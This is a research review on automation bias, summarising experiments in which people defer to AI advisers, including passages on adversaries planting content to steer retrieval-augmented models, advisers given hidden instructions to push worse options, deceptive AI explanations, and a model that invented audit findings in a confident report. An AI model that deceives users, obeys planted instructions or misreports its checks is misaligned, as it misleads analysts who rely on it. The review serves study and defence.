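People might defer less as they discover a model's weaknesses. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, facts and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right every time, half the time or never in the conversations that established its record.

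When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which model to trust. They relied on the helpful model 67 percent of the time and on the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent. Despite this difference, Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

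Trust in the model was high from the beginning and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants trusted model advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. Conversations with a model were also much more persuasive than a bare statement of its answer, which is some reason to expect people to defer more to an agent that discusses its reasoning than to a simple prompt on a screen.

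The questions made it hard to detect bad advice. Ninety students who tried them in advance got 47 percent right on average, slightly worse than guessing, and participants in the first experiment were not allowed to look anything up. An analyst with access to the source reports should do better on facts. On judgments, the analyst is more like the participants who got no feedback. An analyst who wrote that the brigade was likely to attack will know in two weeks whether it did. But that one outcome is weak evidence of whether the judgment was good, because an event with a probability of 70 percent fails to happen three times in ten. Judgments about a government's intentions may never be confirmed.

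*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Peter Zhang, 2023), an experiment with 118 students, found that whether the advice was correct did not significantly affect how much weight students gave it. However, they gave advice more weight after they had received accurate advice.

People's impressions of the advice may not help much. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option, such as a product that would lock the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised the preference for inferior options by as much as 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, yet between 76 and 87 percent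 of participants called them helpful. Unlike the data analysts, these people deferred to advice designed to be worse, although the researchers had decided which option was best.

Clear evidence of errors reduces reliance, but perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of those attempts, and participants saw a summary of its record. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. If the tool's success rate stayed the same, a person who cared only about the expected reward should bid 50 cents multiplied by that rate.

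| Failures in ten attempts | Expected reward | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The expected reward fell by 20 cents between the best and worst tools, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. Compared with the expected reward, people greatly undervalued the good tool and slightly undervalued the poor one. Low bids may have been sensible, because people had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and some would have disliked the risk. But those reasons do not fully explain why the bids varied so little with the tool's record.

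Anthis and colleagues expected people to lose more trust when the tool failed at easy diagrams than at hard ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly (p = 0.161). If the same were true of text, an analyst who caught a model in an elementary mistake, such as placing a town in the wrong country, would not become much more cautious than one who caught a subtle mistake. The comparison is uncertain, however, because anyone can see whether a simple diagram is right. Most errors in a draft judgment are much harder to see, so analysts would often notice fewer of them to learn from.

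### When deferring is the better policy

Deferring can be the right policy when the model is better at the task, as it was in the medical experiment. Participants got 45.7 percent of the questions right on their own and 57.5 percent after reading the models' analyses. The models were right in 65.0 percent of those cases. Assuming that each analysis made the model's answer clear, participants would have scored higher by adopting it every time, so on average they deferred too little.

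A high wrong-acceptance rate does not always mean that people are using a tool badly. An analyst who always adopts the model's answer will accept every wrong answer it gives, which is a wrong-acceptance rate of 100 percent. But if the model is right 95 percent of the time, that analyst will still make fewer mistakes than one who works alone and is right 70 percent of the time.

What matters in a disagreement is who is more likely to be right. On a question with two possible answers, let m be the probability that the model is right and h the probability that the analyst is right. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the model is right when they disagree is

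m(1 − h) / [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

Suppose a model that is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 percent, so the analyst should usually give way. But the 80 and 70 percent have to be the probabilities for the question at hand. If the analyst has read a report that the model never received, the analyst's probability of being right could be well above 70 percent, and the same rule would favour the analyst.

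People often find it difficult to judge how far a model's judgment should replace their own. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes an AI tool for reading medical images that performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment. Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they frequently overrode its confident predictions. Warnings about automation bias could make such mistakes more common.

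Some analysts have gained a great deal from machine verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. Security analysts with the agent gave verdicts that were 77 percent more accurate than a control group's, and found up to 6.5 times as many genuine phishing emails per minute. The agent's ordering of the queue and its explanations of its verdicts both contributed to the gain in efficiency. Bono works for Microsoft, and the average gain does not show how often analysts accepted a wrong verdict, but the improvement was large and came from a randomised trial of professional work.

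Forecasting is closer to intelligence analysis, because forecasters must put probabilities on events that have not happened yet. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to make six forecasts with help from a language model. Those with either of two capable assistants were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical predictions. One of the two assistants helped even though it had instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happened in the past). It is hard to know how general the benefit is, because there were only six questions and one had an unusually strong influence on the results. The models were also far weaker than current ones.

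Better models may give better forecasts, but they may also be more convincing when wrong. Jones and colleagues cite 2026 research by J. Liu and others, which included forecasting questions and found that language models convinced people of both true and false statements more effectively than human participants did. An assistant can therefore improve forecasts in one experiment and worsen them in another, depending on what it argues for.

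A forecaster who does not know whether to trust the model can also defer partly, by averaging the two probabilities. A common measure of a forecast's error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. If the analyst's forecast is p, the model's is q and the outcome is x, then

[(p + q)/2 − x]² = ½[(p − x)² + (q − x)²] − (p − q)²/4

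The last term means that the average of two forecasts has a smaller error than the mean of their errors, unless the forecasts are identical. Suppose the analyst puts the probability of an attack at 40 percent, the model puts it at 80 percent, and the attack happens. Their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.20, while the average forecast of 60 percent has an error of 0.16. The model's forecast alone would have been better still, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand. The benefit depends on the forecasts being different, so an analyst who saw the model's 80 percent first and settled on 75 would gain very little from averaging.

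None of these calculations helps with a choice that has no right answer, such as which of two months' fuel deliveries to use for comparison. In that case, the analyst can make both comparisons. If they lead to the same judgment about the brigade, it does not matter which one the model used. If they lead to different judgments, readers of the assessment need to know that the judgment depends on the choice of month.

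## What happens when an adversary has planted the false content?

A language model that misreads a report about fuel deliveries could mislead the analyst in any direction, but an adversary plants false content to make the analyst believe something specific. If the army near the disputed border is about to attack, its government may want foreign analysts to think it is only holding an exercise. The two reports of a scheduled exercise, which a careful analyst would be glad to find among the forty, could then be false.

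An adversary can plant false content in open sources, such as news sites and social media, where an analyst could find it without using AI. The content can also be among the documents that a retrieval-augmented tool fetches, where the adversary may have written it to steer the model rather than to persuade a person. If someone has tampered with the model or its instructions, the false content can be in the model's answer.

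A model that accurately summarises a fake news article repeats the article's false claims. An analyst who accepts the summary makes a commission error, but might also have believed the article itself. Comparing analysts who use the model with a control group that reads the same planted documents unaided would show the model's effect. The model could make the deception more convincing by removing signs of a fake, such as an unfamiliar outlet or odd phrasing. It could also help expose the deception by pointing out a contradiction in documents that nobody has time to read.

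### Why planted content can be harder to catch

Opening a citation helps an analyst notice when a summary misreports its source, but not when the source itself is false. If the adversary has planted an article about an exercise, the link in the summary leads to an article that exists, and the cited passage matches the summary. An analyst who checks it may become more confident in the false claim.

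Analysts also look for corroboration, which an adversary can supply. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an exercise at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report of one is three times as likely to appear if the exercise is real. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The odds become 27 to 4, a probability of 87 percent. If the second and third reports merely copy the first, they add nothing, and the probability is 43 percent. If an adversary would have published all three whether or not there was an exercise, even the first report adds nothing and the probability should stay at 20 percent. An analyst cannot tell which of these calculations applies from a summary that mentions only "several reports of an exercise."

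Consistent planted content can also make the one genuine report look mistaken. An adversary does not always need analysts to believe the content, because decoys that set off false alarms waste their time and may lead them to ignore a tool that is working properly.

### Security professionals and fabricated threat reports

An early human test of planted text used reports about computer attacks, which security staff collect from public sources much as intelligence analysts collect news. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a very small model by today's standards, further on security reports, then had it continue the first sentences of real reports. Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each labelled 28 real and 28 generated texts as true or fake.

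The professionals wrongly labelled 220 of the 280 generated texts as true (79 percent), but they also labelled 206 of the 280 real texts as true (74 percent). They accepted about three-quarters of each kind and could not tell them apart. By these counts, they labelled 47.5 percent of the texts correctly, although the paper's discussion gives an accuracy of 36.8 percent.

Participants were not allowed to use a search engine, which probably made a large difference. One generated text described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian and based in Moscow, a mistake that a quick search would have exposed. On the other hand, participants knew that some of the texts were fake, whereas an analyst reading the news gets no such warning. The labels were also a little crude, because a generated text could contain true statements.

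In this test, expertise alone did not protect readers from fake reports. The test did not measure automation bias, because no AI tool recommended the reports or presented them as reliable. The fakes that participants caught contained more language errors than those they missed. Current models make few such errors, so this clue has presumably lost most of its value.

Ranade and colleagues also passed a generated text through software that collects facts from threat reports into a database. The database returned a false detail about a real attack alongside the true ones. An analyst who queried it would have seen the planted detail without the clumsy sentence it came from.

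### When the tool gives a false all-clear

In his trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, Bono tested how professionals respond when the tool's own verdict is false. The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono falsified some of its verdicts. For example, he changed the verdict on a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 to harmless and attached the agent's reason for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure the false reasons did not obviously conflict with the emails.

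The participants were 167 professional security analysts. Of these, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, 52 worked without any AI, and the rest had their emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. Everyone judged 25 emails, including one with a false "harmless" verdict and one with a false "malicious" verdict, and could open a folder of evidence on each. The table shows how often people's judgments matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its matches are coincidental.

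| Agent's verdict | Matched by analysts who saw it | Matched by control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, false | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Harmless, false | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent falsely cleared a malicious email, 46 percent of the analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of the control group, who worked without the agent. The false verdict therefore accounts for about 29 of the 46 percentage points. This is unusually clear evidence of automation bias in professionals, because the evidence against the verdict was available. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the 46 percent represents about 26 people.

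False alarms had no significant effect. Analysts spent more time on malicious emails when they could see the agent's verdicts, which suggests that they treated an alarm as a reason to investigate and an all-clear as a reason to move on. If intelligence analysts behave the same way, a planted report of a harmless exercise may be more dangerous than a planted report of an attack. But nearly half of the control group also misjudged the emails with false alarms, so these emails may have looked suspicious on their own. A sample this small could also hide a moderate effect.

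The analysts had good reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that 95 percent of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and in the experiment this was true. For every 100 emails that the agent cleared, analysts who saw the verdicts would raise about 20 fewer false alarms than the control group and miss one or two more attacks. Bono awarded four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so deferring gained the analysts more points than it lost them.

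An adversary can change this calculation because the 95 percent figure is an average over past emails, and an attacker's emails are not typical of those. If a share s of the cleared emails is malicious and analysts behave as they did in the trial, following the agent gains 0.21(1 − s) points per cleared email and loses 4 × 0.29s. The loss exceeds the gain once s is above about 15 percent. An attacker who found a kind of malicious email that the agent reliably clears could push s above that level before anyone revised the 95 percent figure.

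Bono instead uses the same results to recommend that analysts not review the agent's all-clears, since they mostly agree with them anyway. Skipping these reviews accounts for roughly four-fifths of the agent's productivity gain, so the recommendation makes sense if the agent rarely misses an attack. But 54 percent of the analysts who saw a false all-clear still caught the attack, which everyone would have missed without a review.

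### Explanations written for false verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tried to separate the effect of a false verdict from that of a false explanation. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI verdict and could revise their answer. About half saw only the verdict, and the others also saw an explanation. Roughly half of the feedback was deceptive, calling true headlines false or false headlines true.

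GPT-3, an older model, wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim with a detailed account of a nationwide bus tour.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, reports the effect sizes. Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. About 70 percent of the total shift came from the verdict alone. This fits the earlier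 finding by Kim and colleagues that people are only slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with an explanation.

The larger effect on true headlines suggests that discrediting a true report may be easier than getting people to believe a false one. An adversary who wants to hide an attack might then have more success casting doubt on genuine reports of ammunition deliveries than inventing an exercise. The difference could also be due to people's initial beliefs, since belief in a headline that already seems false can't drop much further.

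The same problem affects the study's best-known claim, that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues measured persuasion as the change in a person's rating, and found that deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.40 points more than honest ones did for true headlines and 0.29 more for false ones. But someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, and can move down three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being better written or more convincing. The researchers also did not preregister this comparison.

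Logically invalid explanations, which would not support the verdict even if they were true, raised belief in false headlines by about 0.35 points less than valid ones did. This is mildly encouraging for analysts, whose training includes examining arguments. However, people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after seeing a deceptive AI explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause, but participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so the explanation may have made them feel better informed.

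The earlier draft also covers about 600 people who judged trivia, and the researchers' checks of that material appear to have missed at least one error. The draft labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The error does not affect the results for headlines, but it shows how an explanation can make a false label look reasonable even to people who are looking for errors.

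### A game with a hidden disinformer

Analysts usually discuss evidence with colleagues, who might notice a planted claim that one person had missed. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied group discussion among 25 people in Singapore who played an online version of the party game Werewolf. Each group of five had a secret "disinformer", a moderator whose role was known to the group, and three ordinary users. The groups debated subjects such as euthanasia and foreign workers, then voted on who the disinformer was. Everyone could search the web and consult a private chatbot, an uncensored version of the open model Mixtral, which is now old.

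Over 20 rounds, the disinformer received the most votes in five and tied for the most in one. Since the moderator's role was public, there were four suspects, and a group guessing at random would also have been right in about five rounds. One group was right from the start and another worked it out by the final round, so the game doesn't show that people can never detect disinformation. The disinformers also had a vote, and one group began taking turns to accuse each other so that they could share the prize money.

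Players often judged how people behaved instead of whether their claims were true. One group spent three rounds suspecting an honest player who held a minority opinion. In another, the disinformer wrote that education has no correlation with earnings. Only one player objected, and the group continued to suspect that player because of their emotional posts. An intelligence office could make a similar mistake by treating the one report that disagrees with the others as suspicious.

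The chatbot was not the main influence on these decisions. Three players pasted the discussion into it and asked who the disinformer was, but its suggestions rarely matched the players' votes. Another player asked it whether the disinformer's claims were accurate, was told they were not, and used this against the disinformer. Lim and colleagues present the study as exploratory. The players were debating opinions as well as facts, so their votes can't be used to calculate how often people wrongly accept planted claims.

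### Red-team exercises

A 2026 dissertation on automation bias in military cyber-intelligence, deposited in the research repository Zenodo, reports 50 red-team exercises, in which one side plays the adversary and the other tries to detect or stop it. On average, analysts alone detected 46.3 percent of the adversarial attacks, AI alone detected 38.5 percent, and the two together detected 71.3 percent. The combination did best against every type of attack.

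The combined figure is surprisingly high. If analysts and the AI detected attacks independently, multiplying their miss rates shows that at least one of them would detect about 67 percent of attacks (1 − 0.537 × 0.615). Real teams might exceed this if each was good at detecting what the other missed. But deference usually lowers the detection rate, as it did among the security analysts who accepted false all-clears. A result above 67 percent would be less surprising in a computer simulation, because the designer decides how the human and machine results combine.

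The dissertation's abstract does not specify whether people or software played the two teams. It reports that another part of the project used agent-based modelling, a form of computer simulation, for 100 scenarios about how errors spread through organisations. Until it is clear who took part in the exercises, the 71.3 percent figure is better treated as a hypothesis than as a detection rate for human analysts.

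The dissertation also reports an experiment in which 156 participants made decisions on intercepted signals, imagery and open-source material at two levels of ambiguity. The control group had no help. The other groups used adversarial questioning, generated alternative scenarios, or had aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over the control group, and it helped more when the material was ambiguous.

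This would be an important result if it came from serving analysts. The reported effect is 1.30 standard deviations, well above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large. But the abstract doesn't include the participants' occupations or how they were recruited, and it doesn't rule out simulated participants. The 13 points are also a gain in overall accuracy, not a fall in the wrong-acceptance rate.

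Military writers have proposed exercises that come closer to an officer's or analyst's work. *Bias Vs. Bots* describes training built on a fictional scenario called Operation Broken Signal, in which officers must lead while an adversary disrupts, distorts and shapes information. The training is meant to get officers to check their own thinking as they make military decisions. Organisers could also use it to measure automation bias by recording which false reports each officer saw and which they acted on.

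### Whether a second model can catch it

An agency could use another model to look for planted content before an analyst sees it. In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris propose using language models to check whether threat reports are authentic, and note that there is little research on detecting fabricated ones.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested Gemini 3.0 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, on a simpler version of the problem. They took published papers on medicine and supply chains and planted three errors in each. The errors were a spelling mistake, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations"), and an absurd substitution (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked the model to find the errors.

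| Test | Documents | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Batches of three and seven | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Six batches of eight | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the last test, the model returned a neat table of errors with page numbers and reasons, and no mention of any difficulty. Many of the errors did not exist. The invented ones included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", which resembled the absurd errors the researchers had planted. An analyst who received this table would have thought the documents had been checked.

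Parekh and colleagues conclude that the model's performance collapsed in large batches. But those batches held eight documents each, only one more than the batch of seven in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. One extra document can hardly explain a fall from 71 to 2.8 percent. The model had to fetch every document from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to open them. If so, the invented findings are still a serious failure, but the cause was missing documents rather than too much text. The experiment used one model and ran each test once, so it cannot settle the question.

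The results from the smaller tests may matter more for intelligence work, because an adversary is more likely to reverse a claim than to plant an absurd error. In those tests, the model found nine of 12 absurd errors but only six of 12 reversed claims. With so few errors of each type, the difference is only suggestive.

Parekh and colleagues recommend searching the source text for every error the model reports, which would have exposed the squirrel and the toaster immediately. But the search cannot reveal errors the model missed, and it works only because the model's task was to find particular words. If a planted article is entirely false, every quotation from it will still match the source text.

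A reversed claim is also easier to detect than a good deception, because the rest of the paper usually contradicts it. A second model that reads only the same planted articles as the first has no contradiction to find. It would need other information, such as who published each article, whether several articles share an origin, or satellite images. Ranade and colleagues suggest scoring reports on their novelty, consistency, origin and trustworthiness. Consistency is the riskiest of these to rely on, since an adversary can create it by publishing the same story in several places.

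### How little researchers have measured

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reviews 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence (work with public sources) and related fields. More than 20 name invented content as a concern. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it, and reported a rate of 4 percent under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. Researchers tested the agentic systems, which choose their own tools and carry out several steps, only in conditions where no adversary was trying to deceive them. The reviewers selected the studies partly by expert judgment, so they may have missed some, but they are unlikely to have missed a large body of adversarial tests.

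The review also found far more work on collecting and analysing information than on verifying it. A 4 percent error rate measured without an adversary is weak evidence of how reliable a system will be when it reads planted documents, because a model can mislead its reader by accurately repeating a planted claim, without inventing anything.

The experiment on AI-generated images by Kamali and colleagues did involve intelligence analysts. The 32 participants, about a third of whom had no professional experience of digital forensics, made 2,544 judgments of single images. They were asked whether each image was fake, but a planted article in a summary's list of sources comes with no such question.

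## How do these results differ from older findings on machine cues in imagery?

Long before software wrote summaries, it marked targets in military images for people to confirm. Developers hoped these programs would eventually work alone, but programs sensitive enough to find most targets also raised too many false alarms, so people still had to check the results. Some experiments with these programs recorded what people did when the software was wrong, which makes them a useful comparison for studies of language-model summaries.

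### False boxes in radar images

In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base searched radar images for a Scud missile launcher. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. Every image contained the launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. Participants saw 180 images without help and the same 180 with four white boxes on each, marking the places a detection program had ranked highest. In a third of the images with boxes, all four were on trees, bushes or other background. Participants could choose any object, boxed or not, and could switch the boxes off.

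On average, people found the launcher in 79 percent of images both with and without boxes, although the boxes made them more confident. These averages combine very different percentages of launchers found.

| Help given | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
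| Boxes on the launcher and the truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

False boxes did no harm on open ground, where the launcher was easy to see. When it was beside the trees, people with false boxes found it 19 percentage points less often than people without boxes. They apparently relied on the boxes more when they could not easily find the launcher themselves.

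The size of this effect is uncertain, because the first row averages all 180 images and each of the other rows covers only 60. The program may have missed the vehicles in images that were also hard for people. On open ground, people did best when every box was wrong and worst when three were right, which suggests the sets of images differed in difficulty. Comparing each set with the unaided results for the same images would have avoided this problem.

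Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, found a similar tendency in professionals. They tested 12 expert radar-image analysts from the Israeli Air Force on images that each contained 10 to 18 objects. Red rectangles marked some objects as targets, and the experimenters told the analysts what share of the marked objects really were targets. The analysts also judged mirror images of the same scenes without the rectangles.

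| Stated reliability | Targets chosen, with and without the aid | Other objects chosen, with and without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% and 58% | 27% and 18% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 23% and 24% |
| 33% | 52% and 66% | 21% and 26% |

With the most reliable aid, the analysts found more targets but also chose more of the wrong objects. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such results, separates people's ability to tell targets from other objects from their willingness to call something a target. The measure of ability is

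d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of targets that people choose, F is the share of other objects that they choose, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that people tell the two apart better. The average rates in the first row give a d′ of about 1.16 with the aid and 1.12 without it, so the aid made analysts readier to choose an object but hardly any better at choosing the right ones. Setter and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own analysis.

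The false-alarm results were only borderline significant. They also cover every non-target in the images, including those the machine did not mark, so they cannot be used to calculate how often people accepted the machine's wrong marks.

### Targets without a cue

A correct cue can also cause an error by drawing attention away from something else. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight soldiers and eight civilians search a simulated landscape for tanks, soldiers and land mines. Arrows pointed to half of these targets. Occasionally the landscape also contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else. The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the device.

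*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) describes a later experiment in which 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were right either every time or 75 percent of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets but drew less attention away from unexpected ones. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports the same pattern, probably from some of the same work.

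These are omission errors. The object was in the scene and people knew it was important, but the machine had directed them elsewhere.

Better cues may make errors of both kinds more common. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) asked 56 people wearing augmented-reality headsets, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view, to find one object among 48 in a room. They found that the cue that helped most when it was right was also the one people most often followed without careful examination when it was wrong.

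### Ignoring the aid after false alarms

False alarms can also make an aid useless. See and colleagues describe a 1986 radar study by Jauer and others in which people designated the right target 67 percent of the time unaided. They reached 90 percent with an aid that raised one false alarm per image, but stayed at 67 percent when the aid raised three.

In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, people rated the military value of simulated recognition systems and saw little value in those that performed below a certain level. See and colleagues, who summarise the study, put that level at finding 70 percent of targets with no more than one false alarm per image. Participants in another early study were uneasy when there were too few false alarms, perhaps because they wondered what the system was missing.

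But people do not reliably abandon a poor aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect automation, cites Maltz and Shinar, among others, in saying that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75 percent of the time, even when they would do better without it. Their reliance varies with how obvious the aid's errors are and whether it tends to miss things or raise false alarms.

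### Friend or enemy

In the more recent experiments, the machine names the object instead of pointing to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants could tell from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to look. For most pictures, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the recommendation was right.

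Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. This rate combines right and wrong advice, so it does not measure automation bias. It also includes cases in which the advice agreed with the participant. If half the advice was right, it contradicted participants about half the time whatever their accuracy, because a participant with accuracy p disagrees with it in ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½ of cases. Participants would then have followed at most about 46 percent of the advice that contradicted them.

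People switched more often when the pictures were harder, and less often when they had done well during practice. Knowledge of AI had a less obvious effect. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier pictures, which showed enough of the aircraft for participants to check the answer.

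When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in 8.3 percent of cases and the public in 18.2 percent. These rates are adjusted for differences such as age, practice score and background in AI. Kahn and colleagues also report unadjusted rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but these appear to be shares of all the AI advice on the easier pictures, and about half of that advice was right.

Even the higher figures understate how often people ended up agreeing with wrong advice, because someone who was already wrong could not switch to it. On the practice pictures, the public was right 52 percent of the time, little better than chance, and the cadets 77 percent. If their accuracy was the same on the easier test pictures, about 48 percent of the public would have started with the wrong answer and another 18 percent would have switched to it, for a wrong-acceptance rate of roughly 66 percent. The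 same calculation gives about 31 percent for the cadets (23 + 8).

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of aversion to AI. If about half the advice was correct, they would mean that people rejected around 90 percent of the correct advice. But the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, so they would usually have agreed with correct advice already. The counts therefore seem to include people who started with the right answer and kept it.

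The cadets paid more attention than the young members of the public to what they were told about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested, while the public group responded almost the same way to both. The cadets' response was sensible, although the well-tested adviser was no more accurate in the experiment.

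West Point training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft.

### A box and a paragraph

None of these experiments gave the same people both text and images. Any contrast between the two is therefore an inference from studies with different participants, tasks and error rates. However, some of the studies tested the likely cause of a difference within one medium.

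A false box on an image is one mistake in one place, while a false claim in a summary can appear among seven true ones. Summaries also present their claims as facts. In the radar experiment, participants knew that a box meant only "look here", because at most one of the four boxes could be on the launcher. The best evidence that these differences matter comes from research on text alone. In the CSIRO study, explanations reduced accuracy on answers with several parts but not on simple ones such as a location.

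When a machine marks an image, the evidence is also usually in view, because the box lies on top of it. Someone reading a summary of forty reports may not have the reports open. This difference depends partly on how developers build the tool, since they can put source text beside a summary, and in one fact-checking experiment most people read the source text when it was there. Having the evidence in view did not fully protect people in the image experiments. Beside the trees, they did worse with false boxes even though they could see the whole radar image.

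Checking a box on an image may take only another look. People who found the launcher took about five and a half seconds per image on average, including the search. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people with Wikipedia passages took about two and a half minutes per claim. The experimenters chose both tasks, though, and an analyst can spend much longer on a difficult image than on a simple sentence. Using evidence about an image aid can also take time. See and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could ask the machine for the closest match to each object and its confidence in that match took about 25 percent longer to decide than people without the aid.

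The contrast seems clearest for omissions. If a machine fails to mark a launcher, the launcher is still in the image, but a fact that a summary leaves out is not in front of the reader. Still, the image experiments show that people also miss things they could have seen. Experimenters have measured such misses in imagery, but the studies of analysts using summaries did not count omissions in a way that allows the rates to be compared. The aircraft experiments could not measure omissions because participants without a recommendation had no chance to revise their answer.

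Unlike a box on an image, text can also include reasons for a conclusion. The agent that data analysts followed in 86 percent of their decisions, for example, could answer objections. Some image aids do offer limited support. In a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, summarised by See and colleagues, one aid showed the three known targets that most resembled each marked object. Of the three aids tested, it produced the best performance when the marks were accurate and the worst when there were many false alarms, although people still did better with it than with no aid. Explanations in text have a similar effect, which suggests that the problem is persuasive support in general, and that text makes such support easy to provide.

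Errors seem to lower trust more in imagery, but the experiments differed in what people knew about those errors. The Israeli analysts knew the aid's exact reliability and became more cautious when it was low. People similarly learned from feedback to distrust a bad language model. Image analysts may get more feedback than other analysts, for example when a later image or a patrol shows what was there. Feedback alone could explain the difference in trust.

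### Is text worse?

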